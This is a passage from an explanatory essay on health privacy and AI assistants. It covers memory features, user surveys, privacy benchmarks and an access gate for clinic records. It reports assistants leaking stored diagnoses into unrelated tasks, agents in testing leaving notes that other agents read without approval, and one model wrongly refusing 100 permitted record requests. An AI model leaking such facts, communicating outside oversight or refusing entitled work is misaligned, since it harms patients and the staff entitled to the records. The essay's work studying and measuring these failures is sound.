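The sharing alleged in the Hims & Hers complaint would violate both standards. Under contextual integrity, a customer who describes a medical condition to get treatment is taking part in health care, and advertising platforms have no role in treating her. Under reasonable expectations, a court would ask how a reasonable person in her position would feel about the sharing, and the company's assurances would strengthen her claim.

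The standards can lead to different conclusions if a company openly says that it shares customers' medical conditions with advertisers. Under the reasonable expectations standard, if "expect" means "predict", customers who have read the policy have little ground for complaint. They still have one under contextual integrity, because a notice does not make advertising a purpose of health care. They also have one under Taylor's test, since they may have reason to expect the sharing but no reason to accept it.

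The two standards can also conflict over a use that benefits health. The European regulation will make data from wellness apps available for research, including research into new treatments. An analyst using contextual integrity might approve of researchers studying sleep data from people's watches, if the results helped patients and the safeguards worked. But someone who bought a watch to time her runs may not know that its data could be used for medical research, so the reasonable-expectations standard would require telling her first.

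The regulation is stricter about sharing the same data with her own doctor than with researchers. A wellness app that connects to medical record systems can add her data to her record only with her consent, and she can choose which types to include. For research, her data are available unless she opts out. The difference is partly defensible, because researchers work with coded or anonymous data in a secure system while her doctor sees her name. But a user who never hears about the research cannot opt out of it. Countries may add their own safeguards for app data, and they could start by requiring each app to tell its users about the opt-out.

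## Do AI assistants keep health information within its context?

Unlike a watch that sends its owner's sleep data to researchers through a channel lawmakers designed, an AI assistant can carry health information from one part of a person's life to another without any such channel, because the same program helps with all of them. Suppose the patient with depression asks a chatbot whether her new antidepressant causes insomnia. The next week, she asks it to write to her manager and request Thursday mornings off for appointments. A tactful human helper would leave out the depression, but the chatbot might mention it, because many assistants now have a memory feature that saves facts from past conversations and feeds them into later ones.

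Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant about insomnia, and her diagnosis later appears in an email to her manager. Contextual integrity treats these as two separate flows of information. Her question goes to the assistant, and to the company that runs it, on the understanding that the answer will help her with her health. The email takes the diagnosis to her manager, who has no role in her treatment. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that lawful collection is not enough. The user gave the information voluntarily and may even have turned on the assistant's memory, but she did not agree to her health information appearing at work.

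### Separate products for health

AI companies have started to separate health conversations from the rest. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, point to ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, which isolate health-related use from other applications and manage its data separately. They recommend this approach because people want different kinds of protection for different tasks. All 11 publicly available privacy tools they examined offered general protection for chatbot use rather than protection designed for a particular setting such as medicine.

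A separate health product protects only what people say inside it, and people also mention their health in ordinary chats. A request for time off, for example, can concern both work and health. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found health information in the saved memories of 35 per cent of them. The system had created 96 per cent of all the entries without a request from the user. An assistant that a patient uses on her own probably falls outside HIPAA for the same reason that most fertility apps do, so in the United States her protection depends heavily on what the company promises and whether it keeps those promises.

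### What chatbot users accept

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, ran a vignette survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Nearly half had used it for health or wellness advice, and about a quarter for mental health support. In each scenario, someone had shared the respondent's conversations with an outside party. The researchers varied seven details:

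- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, such as training AI, advertising or assessing mental health
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the company had asked for consent, only informed the user or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether a program had removed identifying details

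Each person rated 30 scenarios from 0 to 100 for how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, well below the neutral point of 50. Only three details of the scenarios made a clear difference, and Tran and colleagues class all three as transmission principles. Failing to tell users lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for their consent, leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by a little over 1. Even with all three safeguards in place, the estimated rating for sharing everything with a hospital to improve AI was only about 41, compared with about 34 without them.

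The recipient, the purpose and whether the conversations were about health had no detectable effect. The result for recipients seems to conflict with the earlier surveys, in which people were far more willing to share health data with a doctor than with most other recipients, but none of the recipients in this survey was treating the respondent. A hospital that obtains someone's chat history to train an AI model is closer to a technology company than to her own doctor, and respondents may have seen it that way. The finding about location is less certain than the others, because the published table gives identical figures for China and for a big technology company, which looks like a copying error.

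Respondents also tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 out of 100. Like resigned patients, they predicted a loss of privacy without approving of it. A court that took "expect" to mean "predict" could conclude that these users had little expectation of privacy.

Participants in a study by Tran and colleagues were less willing to share the data that an assistant would need to act for them. When asked whether they would give a chatbot access to their data in return for more personal answers, they gave an average rating of 62.9 for their chat history but only 16.6 for their email.

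### Disabled users and assistants that remember

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled Americans, most of whom used AI assistants at least twice a week. Many avoided naming a diagnosis and gave the assistant an instruction instead. A blind participant, for example, asked it to leave out asterisks because a screen reader would read them aloud. Participants named their conditions mainly when asking medical questions, or when they thought it would save them from explaining all the condition's effects.

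Six participants told the assistant about their disability more freely or with less effort than they would tell a person, because the facts were necessary and it would not judge them. Three told it less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking about the company that stores the conversations. Taheri and colleagues conclude that a chat has two recipients, the assistant and the company, and that people apply different norms to each. They cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60 per cent of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

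This may help explain the flat results of the ChatGPT survey, which asked only about what happens to conversations after the company has them. The interviewees had detailed views about what an assistant should do with a fact because they dealt with assistants every day. Their views about companies were more general, for example that a company should not link data to a name or keep it too long.

Seven participants welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disability again and again. But remembered facts also turned up in the wrong places. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning, and it began ending its answers with a reminder to have them loosen the cap on a water bottle. The same participant asked where to have dinner with a friend and got an objection based on a diet they had discussed with a separate persona. Another participant,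 who did research for clients, found that the assistant had attributed a client's details to them. (All three examples concern what the assistant told the user. An email to an employer would do more damage.)

Two participants said the assistant should bring up a remembered fact only when it is relevant, and one of them also wanted it to explain why it was doing so. Eight discussed a button on each message for choosing whether the assistant should remember it, and four of them did not want one. One pointed out that nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant. This is a serious problem for any privacy control that works at the moment of disclosure, including consent.

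### Turning the theory into a test

Researchers test whether AI models respect such norms by giving a model information and a task, then checking what it discloses. A fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. The invented example below shows how to build one for the patient's assistant. Each row is a piece of information the assistant has stored, and each column is a task the patient might give it.

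| Stored fact | Email asking her manager for Thursday mornings off | New-patient form for a psychiatrist | Application for a bank loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has appointments on Thursday mornings | Share | Share | Withhold |
| She has depression | Withhold | Share | Withhold |
| Her salary | Withhold | Withhold | Share |
| Her husband drinks heavily | Withhold | Disputed | Withhold |

The tester asks the model to write the email and checks which facts it includes. If the email mentions Thursdays and the depression, the model has shared the one fact the task needs and leaked one of the three it should have withheld, a violation rate of 33 per cent. A blank email would have no violations, so a good benchmark also scores whether the model completed the task.

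ConfAIde, an early benchmark of this kind published by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues in 2023, adapted Martin and Nissenbaum's vignettes to language models. It found that ChatGPT disclosed private information in situations where people would not. PrivacyLens tests actions rather than judgements. It follows an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, through a task and records whether it breaks a norm. Testing actions matters because a model might correctly answer that a manager should not learn about an employee's depression and still mention it in an email to that manager.

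Two other benchmarks take their norms from law. GoldCoin generates test cases from HIPAA's provisions. PrivaCI-Bench uses information flows from real court cases, so a judge's ruling determines the right answer. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested seven configurations of recent models on the 214 HIPAA flows in PrivaCI-Bench, asking whether the law permitted each flow, prohibited it or did not apply. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts on 87.8 per cent of the flows. But HIPAA prohibited only 20 of the 214, and the model misclassified 11 of those 20 as permitted.

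### Testing an assistant's memory

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model shares when it has a long memory. It pairs fictional users, each with more than 100 attributes, with varied tasks. The tasks include applying for a bank loan and writing to a landlord, and each pair of attribute and task has a label for whether sharing is appropriate (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). An attribute can be essential for one task and inappropriate for another, so a model cannot do well by always keeping certain facts secret.

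The leading models of the time had violation rates of up to 69 per cent on *CIMemories*. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because the models then tended to share everything or nothing.

Training can reduce leaks, at least for small models. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. An attribute counts as leaked if the model ever discloses it where it should not. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had leaked about 26 per cent of attributes, a version trained with an earlier method about 21 per cent, and a version trained with a new method less than 5 per cent.

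Counting leaks over many tasks is a sensible way to score an assistant that someone uses every day, because a single leak can reveal a condition to a manager. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of mentioning the patient's depression in any one work email, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 62 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 48 emails.

*Privacy Collapse* found that training a model to be more helpful can also lead it to share unnecessary facts, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

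According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), much of the benchmark's released data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the fictional memories also make sense only when read together.

### A gate between the model and the records

Thornton and colleagues think a language model should not make these decisions at all. Their system, Privacy Conductor, is for organisations such as clinics, whose staff use an AI assistant to search records. A conventional program, which they call the gate, controls the assistant's access to the records by applying a policy that an accountable person or body has written. The assistant can retrieve only the information its user is allowed to see.

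Every document has a label with a sensitivity category and a list of roles that may receive it. The clinic also keeps a list of which patients each member of staff is responsible for. When someone asks the assistant a question, the system finds documents that might be relevant but passes only their identifiers to the gate, which checks each one in this order:

1. Does the person have an active role, such as doctor? If not, refuse.
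2. Does the role count in the setting where the person is acting? If not, refuse. A doctor doing administrative work does not count as a doctor.
3. Is the role on the document's list? If not, refuse.
4. If the document is about a patient and its category requires it, is this person responsible for that patient? If not, refuse.
5. Otherwise, permit.

The system fetches documents only after they pass these checks, then gives them to the assistant. For example, only doctors may receive the patient's mental health assessment. A nurse fails the third check, and a doctor at the clinic who has never treated the patient fails the fourth. The patient's own doctor passes. The gate doesn't use the wording of the request, so nobody can obtain the document by phrasing a question cleverly. Like the 2006 formal model of contextual integrity, it blocks anything that no rule permits.

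Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible flows. It permitted 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This confirms that the program works, but the result was almost certain because the same policy defined the right answers.

The more informative experiment replaced the human who wrote the labels with a language model. Models mostly recognised how sensitive a document was, but were much worse at listing who should receive it. The table shows how often each model's labels matched the human's, how many of the 2,520 decisions were wrong as a result, and how many decisions changed when the model labelled the same documents five times.

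| Model | Right category | Right list of roles | Wrongly released | Wrongly refused | Changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking switched off | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
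| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

GPT-5.4 was the best at judging sensitivity and the worst at listing roles. It wrongly released few documents but refused 100 requests that staff were entitled to make. The Claude models changed their decisions more often than the OpenAI models, though the comparison is not quite fair. The researchers could set the OpenAI models to vary their answers as little as possible, but had to run the newest Claude models at default settings.

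Thornton and colleagues argue that the failures occur because a document's contents do not determine who should receive it. HIPAA, for example, limits who may see a record but does not specify which nurse in a clinic should see a particular patient's, so somebody has to decide. If this explanation is right, the stronger models released since would not fix the problem. But a single annotator wrote the reference labels, so the experiment cannot show how often two people at the clinic would have disagreed. The changes between runs are better evidence because they do not depend on whose labels were right.

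### What the gate leaves open

The gate controls what reaches the assistant but not what the assistant writes. If the patient's doctor asks the assistant to draft a letter to her employer, the gate will correctly release her assessment, and the assistant could quote from it in the letter. Labels also apply to whole documents, so the gate must release or refuse all of a record that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code.

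A personal assistant has no clinic to write the policy, so the user would have to write it, perhaps by labelling each memory with the part of her life it came from. Some of Taheri's interviewees already do something similar by hand. One keeps separate accounts for business, personal and hobby use, because separating mixed information is harder than explaining something twice. KC and colleagues likewise want assistants to retain the context in which a user shared information, and to restrict its use elsewhere unless there is an independent justification.

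Such rules would work well for decisions that never change, such as a patient's choice to keep her diagnosis out of anything she sends to work. They would work less well when a fact's relevance depends on the task. The assistant could then show her the remembered fact and ask before using it. People might stop reading these questions if they came too often, as they have with cookie banners.

### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

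Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of this research uses the theory's vocabulary without its substance. They compared nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and GoldCoin, with Nissenbaum's four theses. Seven described information flows using all five parameters. Only one, the benchmark CI-Bench, treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others focused on stopping leaks of sensitive data, sharing as little as possible or following the law. By their account, none of the nine identified genuine norms or evaluated whether the norms it used were legitimate.

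They object to using law as the standard because an act can be legal but inappropriate. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. In health care, if the company that runs the mood app sent the patient's entries to an advertiser, this would not count as a violation under a benchmark based on HIPAA, because the law generally does not cover such apps.

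Other benchmarks rely on people's opinions. One project had eight annotators rate information flows, and CI-Bench used some of its own authors. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that preferences are only a starting point for finding norms. The surveys of health data support this view, since a model trained on the German answers from 2019 would probably have blocked the sharing of health data for disease control just before the pandemic.

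Researchers who build these systems can reasonably answer that a test of whether a model follows a norm needs the norm as an input, just as a program that checks a hospital's log does. Several deliberately left the legitimacy of norms outside the scope of their work, and CI-Bench acknowledges that its annotations might not reflect norms. Thornton and colleagues explicitly argue that contextual integrity judges a flow of information against an established norm, and that an accountable authority has to say what the norm is.

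This answer is convincing for clear cases. An assistant that tells a manager about an employee's depression fails on any version of the theory, and nobody needs to complete the three layers of evaluation to know that. The answer is weaker for cases like the husband's drinking. Knowing about it may help the psychiatrist treat the patient, but the husband never agreed to share it. A benchmark has to label sharing that fact as appropriate or inappropriate, and a model's answer may be better justified than the label it contradicts. Researchers could reduce the problem by leaving disputed cases out of the score or reporting them separately. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu ask researchers to describe compliance checks and preference measurements as such, but they do not call the existing work obsolete.

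### Judgements that depend on wording

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that a model's answer can also change when a question is rephrased, and that models sometimes favour the first option in a list regardless of its content. A model that seems to accept a flow of health data might therefore only be choosing the first option. Several of the works they reviewed averaged repeated answers to the same question, but none tested different phrasings or reordered the options.

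Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider summarise research that tested several models on existing survey vignettes. The models' judgements differed from one another, especially about conditions such as consent, and changed with the wording. The researchers suggest asking each question in several ways and counting only the judgements that a model gives for most versions.

This would make a benchmark more reliable, but not necessarily an assistant safer. Thornton and colleagues tried something similar, taking the majority of five labels for each document. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of wrongly released flows fell to 33, barely below the best single run. With Claude Sonnet 5 it was 66, worse than any single run. Voting removes random errors, but most runs may share the same mistake, and a patient phrases each request only once.

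### Facts that are harmless separately

Benchmarks like CIMemories score each attribute separately, so they can miss harm that comes from a combination of attributes. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor in a country that lets survivors keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital check-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the applicant as a higher risk.

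They call this a compositional harm, meaning that each step is lawful in itself, each is necessary for the harm, and the whole chain breaks the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information. A regulator who inspected only the chatbot or only the insurer's software would find nothing wrong. The argument rests on an invented case, so it does not show how often this happens.

The example is harder for data protection law than for contextual integrity. An analyst applying contextual integrity would object to the chatbot answering an insurer with something the survivor had said while seeking comfort. An automatic test might miss this, because people routinely mention career breaks on forms. With 100 attributes there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many for people to label for every task. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces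 MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks hidden across separate sessions. A tester could also give the finished form to someone who knows nothing about the applicant and ask what they can infer from it.

### Agents that act in several contexts at once

An agent that carries out a whole task may share information with many recipients after a single instruction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed such systems. In one example, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first still has the address. Similarly, if the patient asked an agent to find her a therapist, it might describe her symptoms to three clinics, two of which have no places.

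Agents can also pass information to one another. KC and colleagues describe an incident during OpenAI's internal testing in July 2026, in which agents left notes in shared file storage that agents working on different tasks found. Nobody had designed or approved that flow.

Participants in the workshop disagreed about what this means for contextual integrity. Some wanted to discard the theory because the norms for agents are not yet well defined. Others thought its basic idea was sound and only its application had to change. Jenkins and colleagues do not take a side, but say that the field needs new theoretical work, partly because agents help to shape the norms.

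For health information, the second view seems more plausible. The clinics, the patient's employer and her insurer all belong to familiar settings, and using software to send the message does not change the norms for what each may learn. The agent's own role is less clear. It could count as the patient's helper, like the typist who handles a doctor's letters, or as a representative of the company that runs it, and different norms apply to each. The patient also cannot approve each recipient beforehand, because it is hard to know whom the agent will contact, but she could set a condition that applies to all of them. For example, the agent could ask each clinic whether it has a place on Thursday mornings, and describe her symptoms only to the one that does.
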